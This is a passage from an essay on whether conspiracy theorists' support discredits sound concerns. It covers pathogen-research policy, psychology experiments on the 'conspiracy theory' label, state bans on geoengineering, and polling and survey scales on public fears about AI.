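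The replacement came more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for experiments that have a "substantial risk" of producing any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct one. If an experiment "could potentially" produce such an outcome, a new independent body must review it first. Researchers who fail to recognise and report that their work has crossed the threshold can lose federal funding for up to five years, so they must judge in advance where a possible risk becomes a substantial one.

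The head of the NIH called this the first explicit prohibition of such research (NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)). The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. CIDRAP expected the policy to take effect in mid-November, but agencies have 180 days under the policy, until mid-January 2027, to publish their guidance. The 2025 suspensions continue until the agencies have published it and the review body exists.

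Supporters of stricter biosafety have therefore won a ban that they had little chance of getting before the pandemic. But they were already making progress without a partisan campaign, through the 2024 policy, which had clearer rules. Lipsitch, who had given that policy an A minus, said the new one could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon she thought the new policy was meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

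The ban also leaves a large gap because it covers only federally funded work. According to the policy, stopping other dangerous research in the United States would require Congress to pass a new law. Scientists who might once have supported such a law now have reason to suspect the motives behind it.

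## Does a claim lose credibility when conspiracy theorists share it?

People who heard in 2020 that the coronavirus might have escaped from a laboratory often heard at the same time that this was a conspiracy theory, that some of its supporters believed the virus was a bioweapon, and that Donald Trump agreed with it. Any of these could have put them off the idea, and the history of the episode can't show which did. Experimenters can separate these influences by changing one detail of a message and keeping the rest the same.

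People may believe a claim less because somebody calls it a conspiracy theory, which is a *label effect*, or because the person making it has alleged a plot. An *association effect* is a change in how people judge a claim because of who else holds it, not because of the evidence. Psychologists have found little sign of a label effect, but strong evidence that people who share conspiracy theories damage their own credibility. They have hardly studied the association effect, which matters most to a toxicologist who has never mentioned a plot but finds conspiracy theorists citing her work.

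### Calling a claim a conspiracy theory

Wood (2016), in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*, expected people to believe a claim less when it was called a "conspiracy theory", but found that they did not. He asked 150 Americans how likely 20 statements were to be true. Fifteen expressed general suspicions, such as that the government is secretly involved in terrorism on its own soil. The other five described things American officials had really done, such as mind-control experiments on citizens without their consent. The statements were called "conspiracy theories" for some participants and "ideas" for others. On a scale from 1 to 5, the general suspicions averaged 2.46 under both labels. The true statements averaged 3.34 as conspiracy theories and 3.23 as ideas, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

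People might already have made up their minds about those subjects, so Wood invented an election scandal in Canada and showed 802 Americans a news story about it. The headline called the accusations either "conspiracy theories" or "corruption allegations". Readers took them about equally seriously either way, rating them 4.81 and 4.89 respectively on a scale from 1 to 7. Wood suggested that films had made conspiracy theories seem romantic, or that politicians had used the term against so many ordinary accusations that it had lost its force.

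The label may seem powerful because people attach it to claims they have already rejected. Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2021), in *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief*, repeated Wood's first experiment with 170 Americans and again found no reliable effect. They also tested whether a claim's plausibility affects how readily people apply the label, by giving 151 Americans either fairly plausible or far-fetched versions of the same four stories. In the plausible version of one story, the Malaysian government was hiding North Korea's hijacking of a missing airliner; in the far-fetched version, it was hiding that a black hole had consumed the plane. People were readier to call the far-fetched versions conspiracy theories. So if a newspaper calls a claim a conspiracy theory and most of its readers disbelieve it, they may have disbelieved it before they saw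 the label.

Accepting that a belief is a conspiracy theory doesn't seem to weaken it either. Prims (2024), in *Call it a conspiracy*, found that people were bad at recognizing which of their own beliefs were conspiracy theories. They improved when Prims gave them a definition and asked them to apply it, but they still believed the theories.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Dentith, Husting and Orr (2024), in *Does the phrase "conspiracy theory" matter*. They showed 1,000 Americans one of three statements about the Kennedy assassination and asked how confident they were, from 0 to 10, that it was true. Confidence averaged 6.25 when the statement said only that Lee Harvey Oswald had not acted alone. Calling that belief a justified "conspiracy theory" made almost no difference, but the average fell to 4.78 when the statement called it unjustified and "just another conspiracy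 theory".

That drop is hard to interpret. People who saw the dismissive version had to disagree with it to show that they believed in accomplices, and survey respondents tend to agree with the statements they read. If this tendency shifted answers toward agreement by about three-quarters of a point, it would explain the whole gap, because it would raise measured belief in accomplices in the plain version and lower it in the dismissive one. Someone could also think that Oswald had accomplices and still agree that this was a conspiracy theory.

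Dentith and colleagues have a stronger case when they complain that other researchers cite Wood's result as evidence for more than it can show. A single headline about a foreign scandal is a weak test of the "conspiracy theory" label. Even if the label doesn't change what people privately believe, it may stop them from saying it in public.

### Scientists who share conspiracy theories

Alleging a plot does far more damage to the speaker's own credibility. Green, Toribio-Flórez and Douglas (2023), in *Impressions of science and healthcare professionals who share anti-science conspiracy theories*, showed 296 people a statement by an unnamed scientist. In one version, the scientist called global warming a myth and accused climate researchers of hiding the truth for money. In the other, the scientist said decades of careful research had shown that the planet was warming. On a seven-point scale,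 the scientist who alleged a cover-up averaged 2.79 for credibility, and the one who defended the research averaged 5.65.

Whether a gap of 2.86 points is large depends on how much people's ratings vary, so psychologists divide the gap by the *standard deviation*, a measure of how far individual ratings typically lie from their group's average. Here the standard deviation was about 1.6 points, which gives an *effect size* of 1.77. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If ratings follow a bell curve and we pick one person at random from each group, the person who read the defence of climate research will give the higher rating about 90% of the time. For Wood's headline, the effect size was 0.07 and the equivalent figure is about 52%, where 50% would mean no difference.

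The credibility penalty for alleging a cover-up was 4.90 points among people with little belief in climate conspiracy theories, but only 0.88 among those with more. The smaller figure describes someone with only moderate belief in such theories, about 4.7 out of 7. People at that level already thought the scientist who alleged a cover-up was the braver of the two, and committed believers might have found that scientist more credible as well.

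A second experiment, with 284 people, mostly students, included a neutral comparison. A doctor who said drug companies were hiding the dangers of mRNA vaccines averaged 3.45 for credibility, compared with 4.97 for one who said the companies openly reported all harmful effects and 5.45 for one who only explained how the vaccines work. So people were marking down the doctor who alleged a plot, not just rewarding the one who defended vaccines. Green and several colleagues had earlier found that people trusted a politician less for sharing a conspiracy theory but thought the politician more able to change things. The scientist and the doctor got no such benefit.

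Neither experiment can show how much of the penalty was for alleging a plot, because the scientist was also wrong about the climate, and people may distrust anyone who is wrong about their own subject. To separate the two effects, Green and colleagues would have needed another scientist who denied global warming without accusing anybody. They also did not ask whether people would believe the same scientist about something else, which matters in practice when a researcher has good data on fluoride but repeats a false story about vaccines.

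Other research suggests that the damage can spread to a person's sound claims. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, gave 439 students invented or obscure scientific claims, such as one that a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers. Each claim came from a named scientist, and some came with a sentence of criticism. Students rated how far they favoured each claim on a six-point scale. These are the average falls in their ratings.

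| Criticism | Fall in rating |
|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.63 |
| The scientist had a financial interest in the result | 0.59 |
| The scientist had fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 |
| Colleagues thought the scientist sloppy | 0.15 |
| The scientist's degree came from a poor university | 0.07 |

The drops for sloppiness and a poor degree were too small to distinguish reliably from zero. The other three did not differ significantly from one another, and an experiment with 199 adults produced much the same pattern. Readers reacted to a suspect motive about as strongly as to a flaw in the study itself, which helps explain why Monsanto's ghostwriting was so useful to the company's critics.

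Barnes and colleagues found that a scientist's dishonesty in one study made people doubt another, but a reputation for incompetence hardly mattered. *Online communication as a window to conspiracist worldviews* reports that people tend to view conspiracy theorists as gullible, crazy and dishonest. In Green's first experiment, alleging a cover-up lowered the scientist's ratings by 2.7 points for honesty and 2.0 for intelligence. If Barnes and colleagues' results apply here, the loss of perceived honesty is the more likely reason for people to doubt that scientist's other work.

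Even opinions that have nothing to do with the subject can affect whom people trust. In 2019 Joseph Marks and colleagues paid people to sort geometric shapes correctly and let them choose whom to ask for advice. People overestimated the skill of those who shared their politics and preferred to consult them, even with evidence that others were better at the task.

People also expect to be stigmatised for defending a conspiracy theory. The psychologist Anthony Lantian and colleagues ran two experiments, each with about 150 French participants, on theories about the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. Some participants had to defend the theories, in an essay or an imagined debate, and others had to criticise them. Dolan (2018) reports in *Study finds conspiracy theories are viewed as a source of social stigma* that the defenders expected their audience to think badly of them and avoid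 them. Even believers expected this, although in one experiment their fear was weaker. Neither experiment tested whether people fear the same treatment for raising a sound concern that conspiracy theorists happen to share.

### When conspiracy theorists merely agree

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether a sound claim becomes less credible when conspiracy theorists agree with it. This is a serious gap, because the worry about absorption depends on the answer. The experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give everyone the same account of the evidence on fluoride and IQ, from the same scientists, and tell only half of them that a group known for conspiracy theories was campaigning about it. They could then compare how many people in each half believed the evidence, would repeat it to a colleague or wanted stricter limits.

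Both versions would need to mention the scientists, because someone who hears a claim only from conspiracy theorists may reasonably conclude that no expert supports it. Once people know what the experts think, the extra supporters should make little difference. For example, if a group campaigns against 90% of dangerous technologies and 90% of harmless ones, learning that it opposes 5G should not change a person's estimate of how dangerous 5G is.

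The closest experiment comes from *Vilification and Values* (Nelson, Gwiasda and Lyons, 2011), which studied how people's opinion of a proposal changes with the groups they associate with it. As described in Ohio State University's *Want to defeat a proposed public policy*, 233 students read a blog post about Augusta National, a golf club that then admitted only men. The post argued for moving a famous tournament elsewhere unless the club changed its policy. Some students read that ordinary citizens were leading the campaign, while others read that its leaders were radical feminists with extreme positions on other issues. The second description made students more inclined to side with the club. Thomas Nelson said the attraction of this tactic was that "you don't have to attack a popular value".

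An opponent of stricter fluoride limits could use this tactic without denying that children's health matters. But the students were judging a proposal, and people may react differently to a factual claim. The students also had reason to care who was behind the proposal, because campaigners with extreme aims might demand more after winning. Hostile descriptions also don't always work. Americans have strong feelings about the word "socialist", but in survey experiments, calling popular welfare policies socialist did little to reduce support for them.

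Political endorsements also have mixed effects. In Stephen Nicholson's survey experiments during the 2008 presidential election, an endorsement by the other party's candidate turned people against a policy, while an endorsement by their own candidate did not win them over. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three experiments in which people were less inclined to follow their own party if they learned that it had adopted its position because of lobbying. Voters may therefore turn against a proposal because it has disreputable supporters. But they often use parties as a guide to policies they have no time to study, and they may not judge evidence about toxicity in the same way.

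An older experiment did involve a factual claim about technology. In a study published in 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. One article argued, correctly, that a nuclear-powered submarine was feasible. Some students were told that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written it, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across articles on four subjects, about 23% of students moved toward the article's position when the source was trusted, after subtracting those who moved away from it, compared with about 7% when the source was distrusted. A sound claim can therefore lose credibility when it comes from a distrusted source. But the students who thought they were reading *Pravda* had no trusted source to confirm the claim, so their caution was reasonable.

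Wood's result with the Canadian scandal is weak evidence in the other direction. His article mentioned people who took the accusations seriously and wanted an investigation. If the headline about conspiracy theories made those people look foolish, readers did not find the accusations less believable as a result. But Wood did not ask what readers thought of these people, so the headline may not have affected their reputation at all.

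*Labeling (Mis)information*, an experiment under way in France and due to run until July 2027, may help answer this question. It asks adults whether they would call various claims conspiracy theories and how true they think the claims are. The planned analysis will examine how people's feelings about a claim's political source affect the label they choose. It will not show whether a claim with respectable sources loses credibility when a conspiracy movement also takes it up.

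### Moderates and radicals in the same movement

Researchers know more about how extreme activists affect the moderates on their own side. Sociologists call this the *radical flank effect*, and it can help or harm the moderates. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. They supported the moderates more if the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The description of the moderates never changed, but they seemed less radical by comparison, and participants identified with them more.

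This result may not apply to scientists whose allies are conspiracy theorists. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg also varied the other group's aims, and found that the benefit came from radical tactics rather than a radical agenda. Conspiracy theorists usually differ from scientists in what they believe. People who burn down phone masts might do more to make a cautious radiation researcher look reasonable than people who only say that 5G causes Covid-19.

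Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They surveyed more than a thousand people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to support Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, more than they had before. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The researchers had no comparison group of people who had missed the protests, and other news could easily have caused such a small rise.

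Radicals can also reduce support for the movement they belong to. In six experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported a movement less when its members took extreme action, such as blocking roads or damaging property. This is compatible with the later findings, because a moderate group can gain from the contrast while the movement as a whole loses. But the moderates gain only if the public can tell them apart from the radicals. The experimenters introduced the moderate group and described what it wanted, whereas nobody does this for a person who questions a phone mast at a council meeting.

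### Legislators, donors and the passing of years

Most participants in the recent experiments were students or people who answered surveys online for a small payment. They risked nothing by taking a claim seriously. A legislator may privately share a concern but refuse to sponsor a bill because an opponent would quote the conspiracy theorists who also support it. A scientist may worry that raising the concern would hurt their chances of getting the next grant. Surveys of the public would miss even large effects of this kind.

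Some historical evidence about donors is more encouraging. In 1984 the sociologist Herbert Haines reported that moderate American civil rights organisations had received more outside money as radical Black groups became prominent in the 1960s. Donors may have seen the moderates as an alternative to the radicals. But much else changed in those years, so the radicals may not have caused the increase. They were also known for militancy, which might frighten donors into supporting moderates in a way that absurd beliefs would not.

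The experiments also provide little evidence about how opinions change over time. Hovland and Weiss did question their students again after four weeks, and the advantage of the trusted sources had disappeared. The students seemed to remember the arguments but no longer associate them with their sources. Later researchers found that a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time only in some conditions, such as when people learn the source after reading the message. People also have fewer chances to forget the source during a long public dispute, as the persistence of the *Dr. Strangelove* joke about fluoride suggests.

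Douglas and colleagues similarly suggest that widespread use of the label may gradually divide people into believers and unbelievers, even if reading it once changes nobody's mind. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, starting before a conspiracy movement took up the concern.

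## Why did association with conspiracy theorists play out differently from case to case?

Opposition to fluoridation stayed on the margins of science for about half a century, while the lab-leak hypothesis became respectable again within about 15 months. Conspiracy theorists had taken up both, so their involvement alone cannot explain the difference.

The table compares what happened to the five concerns. Credibility here means standing among scientists, because nobody has surveyed the public about all five in a comparable way.

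| Case | Credibility | Coalition | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoridation | Health bodies rejected it for decades; the IQ question has had a serious hearing since about 2017 | Birch Society and civil libertarians, later environmental groups and MAHA | Many towns refused fluoride; Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in 2025 |
| Nuclear power | Critics kept a hearing, though most scientists thought the plants safe | Physicists, local residents, state governors | Opponents stopped some American plants; Germany closed all its reactors |
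| GM food | Scientists rejected claims of toxicity but took resistant weeds seriously | Environmental groups, farmers, shoppers, later MAHA | 26 countries with full or partial bans; weak labelling law in the US |
| 5G | Research continued, but evidence of harm stayed weak | Campaign groups, one known for false claims about vaccines | A court faulted the FCC in 2021; the limits have not changed |
| Laboratory leak | Many scientists dismissed it in 2020; respectable from May 2021 | A few scientists, then many more, then the Trump administration | US ban on federal funding for some pathogen research |

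Scientific standing and political success often diverge. Fluoridation's opponents won local votes while most experts thought them cranks. The evidence for a natural origin of Covid-19 grew stronger between 2022 and 2024, and then a government took office that treats a leak as fact. The reasons a concern stayed credible may therefore not explain why it succeeded politically.

### Experts, timing and exposed secrets

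A concern might keep its standing if respected experts voice it. Opponents of nuclear power had physicists such as Henry Kendall on their side. The lab leak hypothesis is a stronger example, because the letter in *Science* restored its standing without decisive new evidence.

But fluoridation had qualified critics too, including dentists and a senior EPA toxicologist. Phone radiation had Ron Melnick, yet fear of phones is still a minority view among scientists. Explaining the differences by expert support is also partly circular. The dental association used its dossier on reputable critics to attack the respect that was supposed to protect their concern, so anyone who counts respected experts afterwards is partly counting those whose reputations survived.

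Timing explains the differences less well. Scientific doubts about fluoride and phone radiation came before the conspiracy theories, but this did not protect those doubts from the association. Stories about a bioweapon came before most scientists had said anything about a laboratory accident, yet the accident hypothesis recovered. Nuclear power doesn't help test this explanation, because LaRouche's movement supported the industry.

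Evidence that officials or companies hid something does not seem to explain why some critics kept their standing and others did not. The AEC's suppressed accident study helped opponents of nuclear power, but the EPA's retaliation against its toxicologist did little for fluoridation's critics, and Motorola's "war-gamed" memo did little for people worried about phones. Monsanto's ghostwriting embarrassed the company without changing scientists' minds about whether GM food is safe to eat. Most of the private messages about the origin of Covid-19 came out in 2023, two years after the lab-leak hypothesis had become respectable.

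This explanation might still hold if what mattered was that the AEC hid an estimate of the harm itself, while the EPA and Motorola only showed hostility to critics. But such a distinction is easy to find once the results are known.

### Local votes, courts and party loyalty

Opponents' opportunities to block a technology explain policy better than their credibility does. Towns could vote against fluoride, governors could refuse to plan evacuations around a reactor, and European countries can each ban GM crops. Americans who fear phone masts have no such power under federal law.

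Opponents have gained less from courts than from votes. One court ruled against the FCC but left its exposure limits in force, appeal judges set aside the fluoride ruling, and the Supreme Court sided with Monsanto. The main exception is the Calvert Cliffs case against the AEC. Local vetoes cannot explain the outcome of the laboratory leak dispute, where supporters of stricter rules had no such veto and won through a presidential order.

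Party loyalty can hinder a concern or advance it. According to Alina Chan, some scientists kept quiet about a possible leak in 2020 because they feared association with Trump. His return to office later led to the funding ban. Critics of GM food, however, won bans in many countries without depending on one party, and conservatism made no difference to Americans' views on GM food.

Kennedy's record in government is also mixed. The EPA is reviewing fluoride, but Trump signed an order to protect glyphosate production and the FCC has not tightened its limits on radio waves. One possible reason is that a sympathetic party acts only when no industry it values objects. Farmers, chemical manufacturers and wireless companies defend glyphosate and phone masts, while dentists and scientists are the main defenders of fluoridation and virus research. This is a guess fitted to four disputes, so it needs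 testing on another.

### What a better comparison would need

Even the most careful reading of these five cases can't isolate one cause. Five explanations, each reduced to yes or no, can combine in 32 ways, and the cases cover at most five of those combinations. The cases also aren't independent, since Kennedy or his former group appears in four of them.

Researchers would do better to start with concerns recorded before anyone knew which ones would attract conspiracy theorists, such as every safety petition sent to a regulator over several decades. People who did not know the outcomes could rate the evidence available for each concern at the time. The researchers would then record when a conspiracy movement first campaigned on each concern. They would compare publications, grants and press coverage before and after that date with those for similar concerns that no movement adopted.

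The sample would have to be fairly large. Even if 60% of adopted concerns lost their standing, compared with 30% of the others, a study would need about 42 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Comparing one concern across countries would also help, because the scientific evidence would be the same while the movements and institutions differed.

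### Solar geoengineering and "chemtrails"

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away, for example by putting fine particles into the stratosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had a similar effect, lowering global temperatures by roughly 0.5°C for about two years, according to *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, 2026). Nobody is doing solar geoengineering on a scale that could affect the climate.

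There are good reasons to be wary. The particles might damage the ozone layer or change rainfall, and stopping suddenly after years of use could cause rapid warming. Environmental groups also fear that governments would use the technology as an excuse not to cut emissions. Many researchers who want to study it share these worries.

Believers in *chemtrails* think the white trails behind aircraft, which are mostly ice crystals, are secretly sprayed poison. Legal Planet's *The Politics of Geoengineering Are Getting Stranger* notes that the belief is older than widespread interest in geoengineering, but that scientists' later proposals to spray particles seemed to confirm it. The American military had also secretly seeded clouds during the Vietnam War, so believers could cite one real case of covert weather modification.

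The theory has taken up much of the public discussion of geoengineering. Buck et al. (2025) cite an estimate that about 60% of what people had written about geoengineering on social media by 2017 was conspiratorial. A later study put the figure at 32% for tweets about putting particles into the stratosphere. The two estimates cover different things, so they do not show that the share fell.

*Conspiracy Theorists and Vaccine Skeptics Have a New Target* (Geoengineering News, 2024), a reposted *New York Times* report, traces the campaign for state bans on geoengineering to Karen MacBeth, a Rhode Island legislator. Her 2014 bill listed plausible risks, including damage to the ozone layer, and left out her belief that aircraft were already spraying. The activist Jolie Diane used the bill as a template for other states. Her website also warns about 5G, GM crops and vaccine mandates. In Tennessee,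 campaigners who had fought vaccine mandates used their contacts to lobby for a ban. The main witness for the ban, a doctor, told legislators that geoengineering was happening across the country and cited a White House report that did not say this.

The Tennessee General Assembly passed the first ban, *Public Chapter No. 709*, in 2024. It prohibits releasing chemicals or equipment into the air for the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather or sunlight. The act itself sets no penalty. Its wording also covers cloud seeding, a decades-old way of encouraging rain or snow over a small area.

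Florida's 2025 law is much harsher. The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025) describes a felony punishable by up to five years in prison and a $100,000 fine, an online form for reporting suspicious activity, and monthly reports from public airports on aircraft with the relevant equipment. Florida had required a licence for weather modification since 1957, but Hester and Segall say nobody had ever applied for one. They found no documented violations of the new law either.

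Louisiana's ban, also from 2025, exempts low-altitude firefighting and crop spraying and lets residents report suspected violations, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2025). The ban does not mention chemtrails, but legislators did when they debated it, according to Axios' *Louisiana among at least 12 states seeking "chemtrail" ban* (2025). None of the three laws would stop aircraft from leaving trails, because airlines do not produce them for the express purpose of changing the weather.

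This case gives some support to the guess about parties and industries. All 15 sponsors of Tennessee's House bill were Republicans (LegiScan's *TN HB2063* (2024)), as were 14 of the 15 sponsors in Louisiana (LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025)). None of the three states that passed bans had a cloud-seeding programme. Committees in three Republican states that do have one, North Dakota, Utah and Wyoming, rejected proposed bans in 2025 (SRM360's *A Growing Number of US States Consider Bills to Ban Geoengineering* (2025)).

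But that cannot explain every case. Legislators in 38 states have introduced 133 bills since 2023, by Hester and Segall's count, and 35 of those states have no outright ban. Only about nine states had active cloud-seeding programmes in 2024, so roughly 26 or more must have had other reasons for not passing a ban. Party control explains some of these cases. In March 2026 Arizona's Democratic governor, Katie Hobbs, vetoed a ban (Office of the Arizona Governor, *Governor Katie Hobbs Legislative Action Update*, 2026), even though the bill covered only solar geoengineering.

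### What researchers and critics say of the bans

The alliance surprised people on both sides. Josh Horton, who studies geoengineering governance, told SRM360 that he and many others had expected conservatives to promote the technology as an alternative to cutting emissions. Benjamin Day of Friends of the Earth, which opposes geoengineering, told the *Times* it was odd to share a goal with groups that showed a "detachment from the truth".

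Geoengineering Monitor, a website critical of the technology, disowns chemtrail believers. It says that their theory discredits serious opposition and that some of them cite its publications as proof. But it grants that the theory could reflect a legitimate distrust of governments, and it has not softened its opposition to geoengineering to distance itself from them. Other critics also still want a ban of their own. Hands Off Mother Earth (2025) calls for an international agreement prohibiting both outdoor experiments and deployment. A handful of state laws falls far short of that, because anyone who wanted to cool the planet could launch from outside those states.

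Researchers mostly object that the bans would prevent the experiments needed to find out how dangerous the technology is. Hester and Segall propose permits for large releases instead. They argue that many people who don't believe in chemtrails also want oversight, and that this wish deserves a better answer than a ban.

Legal Planet suggested in 2025 that some left-wing opponents of solar geoengineering might reconsider if the public came to associate opposition with the populist right. Since then, the Chesapeake Climate Action Network has decided to support careful research, and Hiar (2026), in *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*, reports that several mainstream environmental groups have begun to call for it openly. That association may have influenced them, but continued warming and faltering efforts to cut emissions are reason enough to reconsider.

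### Who is responsible?

One view is that conspiracy movements discredit sound concerns by attaching falsehoods to them. Geoengineering Monitor is a good example, since it never invited chemtrail believers to use its work. Catherine Carstairs's account of why health bodies set aside early worries about fluoride also supports this view. Conspiracy theorists don't always need an official snub to provoke them, either. The White House published its geoengineering report openly, and the witness in Tennessee still treated it as an admission.

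Others blame institutions for driving concerns to the fringe by dismissing them. Their best example is how *The Washington Post* treated Tom Cotton's question about the Wuhan laboratory. Institutions also have more control over how they respond to a question than a toxicologist has over who quotes her.

Two experiments with clouds support this view. In 2024 researchers sprayed sea salt and water into the air at Alameda, California, without telling the city well in advance. The council stopped the experiment, though the city's review had found it harmless. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* attributes the decision to the researchers' secrecy rather than to opposition to the idea itself. In the summer of 2026 a cloud-seeding company similarly surprised residents of Homer, Alaska. The local government responded in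 October by requiring permits, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026). This response is consistent with people mainly wanting a say, but it is a single example, and Segall, who wrote the article, had proposed permits himself.

The historical record may also overstate institutions' responsibility. Agencies and companies keep memos and emails, which courts and legislatures can force them to release, but a scientist who drops a subject because cranks have taken it up may leave no record.

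A third view is that political realignment explains most of the difference. *Untangling Fact From Fiction In The Public's Perception Of Solar Geoengineering* cites a survey published in 2017 in which about 10% of Americans believed in chemtrails, regardless of party. Hester and Segall give the same figure for 2026, though they may be relying on the same survey. If belief has barely changed, it cannot explain why bills spread from Rhode Island to 38 states. Meanwhile, the pandemic created a network of activists with allies in Republican legislatures, and Kennedy joined the government. He has called the state bans "a movement every MAHA needs to support", according to The Blaze, a conservative outlet.

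Realignment also explains how a cause can gain power without regaining its standing. Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in the same year that new research gave more reassurance about the doses used in the United States. But politicians who adopt a cause don't always agree about it. In July 2026, a former Trump adviser urged Republicans to embrace geoengineering research (Hiar (2026), in *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies*). Within two weeks, news came that a conservative group led by lawyers who believe in chemtrails was preparing to sue companies working on the technology (Hiar (2026), in *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification*).

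Each of these accounts fits a different period of the same dispute, so they conflict less than they seem to. With fluoride, the Birch Society did much of the early damage, and the dental profession added to it. Realignment led to the bans decades later.

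## Are conspiracy movements taking up concern about AI?

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A poll published in October by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. Concern differs little by party. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* cites a 2025 Pew poll in which 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI.

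Committed conspiracy believers could account for only a small part of the public's fear that AI threatens human survival. About 10% of Americans believe in chemtrails, for instance, and even if all of them had this fear, they would make up only about a seventh of the people who have it. Milder suspicion is far more common, so the share depends on how much suspicion counts as conspiracy belief.

However, extinction is not most people's main worry about AI. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction lowest among possible concerns, below job losses and the effect on human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That fits the Quinnipiac result, because people can be concerned about a danger when a pollster mentions it but rarely think about it otherwise. It also means a small group of committed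 activists could strongly influence how outsiders see the issue, as Birch Society members did with fluoridation.

The most active opposition is to data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. In March 2026 Gallup found that 71% of Americans would oppose one in their area, compared with 53% who would oppose a nuclear power plant. Bove (2026) reports in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing battle* that only 8% of opponents live near a data centre. Most opponents must therefore object to something other than noise from a nearby data centre, although few supporters may live near one either.

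### Belief in a plot, or fear of AI?

People with a strong conspiracy mentality tend to dislike AI. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Towards AI*, asked 298 people recruited online what they thought and felt about AI and how they would act towards it. They also measured conspiracy mentality and several other personality traits. After controlling for the other traits, age and gender, people who scored one standard deviation higher on conspiracy mentality were 0.22 standard deviations more negative about AI.

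The relationship is modest. Conspiracy mentality alone explained at most about 5% of the differences in attitude, and age mattered nearly as much. The questions were about AI in general, so the survey cannot show whether people with a strong conspiracy mentality share AI safety researchers' fears. Stein and colleagues add that objections to AI are "not necessarily unjustified".

Other psychologists have tried to measure belief in conspiracy theories about AI directly, but they define such theories very broadly. *Suspicious of AI* (2025) reports four studies with 1,897 people. The first, a survey, found that people who saw AI as more autonomous were more likely to believe these theories. Later experiments, including one that compared American and Chinese participants, varied how autonomous AI seemed, and making it seem more autonomous increased belief. In most cases, this was partly because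 people saw AI as a bigger threat to society.

The study counts as conspiracy theories both the belief that the authorities will use AI to oppress humanity and the belief that AI itself will do so. The first could involve a secret plot, but the second needs no human plotters, so it does not fit Douglas and Sutton's definition. More autonomous machines are also harder to control, so people who hear AI described as autonomous have good reason to think it more dangerous. To the extent that the results reflect the second belief, the experiments may have recorded a sensible judgement about risk as a rise in conspiracy belief.

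The AI Conspiracy Beliefs Scale, a questionnaire, has the same problem. Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Future*, wrote 49 statements and kept 30, dropping those that experts judged unsuitable or that did poorly in statistical tests. They tested the scale on 788 Turkish adults, who rated their agreement from 1 to 5. One of the original 49 statements was that AI will surpass human intelligence and become capable of ruling people. That is a forecast about technology, and someone could believe it without suspecting a plot. Another, that a handful of people are behind a world order run by AI, comes much closer to alleging one.

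The results suggest that the scale measures worry about AI at least as much as belief in conspiracies. The table gives the average score for each of the scale's five topics, with women and men combined. It also shows how closely each topic correlated with three measures of anxiety about AI and with a general test of conspiracy belief.

| Topic | Average (1–5) | Correlation with AI anxiety | Correlation with conspiracy belief |
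|---|---|---|---|
| Global control | 3.4 | 0.48–0.52 | 0.44 |
| Disinformation | 3.7 | 0.41–0.47 | 0.42 |
| Human labour and intelligence | 3.9 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.43 |
| Arms rivalry and world peace | 4.0 | 0.47–0.56 | 0.46 |
| Relationships and social influence | 4.0 | 0.43–0.56 | 0.38 |

Every average was above the midpoint of 3, but people agreed least with the statements about global control, the topic that most resembles a plot. Scores on the whole scale correlated at 0.51 with general conspiracy belief and at 0.56 to 0.65 with the measures of anxiety. The scale therefore measures some conspiratorial thinking, although people who tend to agree with any statement would raise all of these figures.

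Graduates averaged 3.75 on the scale, and people who had only finished high school averaged 3.51. In most research, belief in conspiracy theories falls as education rises. The reverse pattern here may mean that more educated people had read more about the risks of AI. But the participants were mostly young volunteers who found the survey through social media, and only 92 had stopped at high school.

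Lin and colleagues write that fears of AI taking jobs, serving as a weapon or destroying humanity "have turned into conspiracy theories". By that standard, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would be conspiracy theorists, because in 2023 they signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A high score on this scale is therefore poor evidence that conspiracy theorists have taken up the concern.

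### How Humans First began

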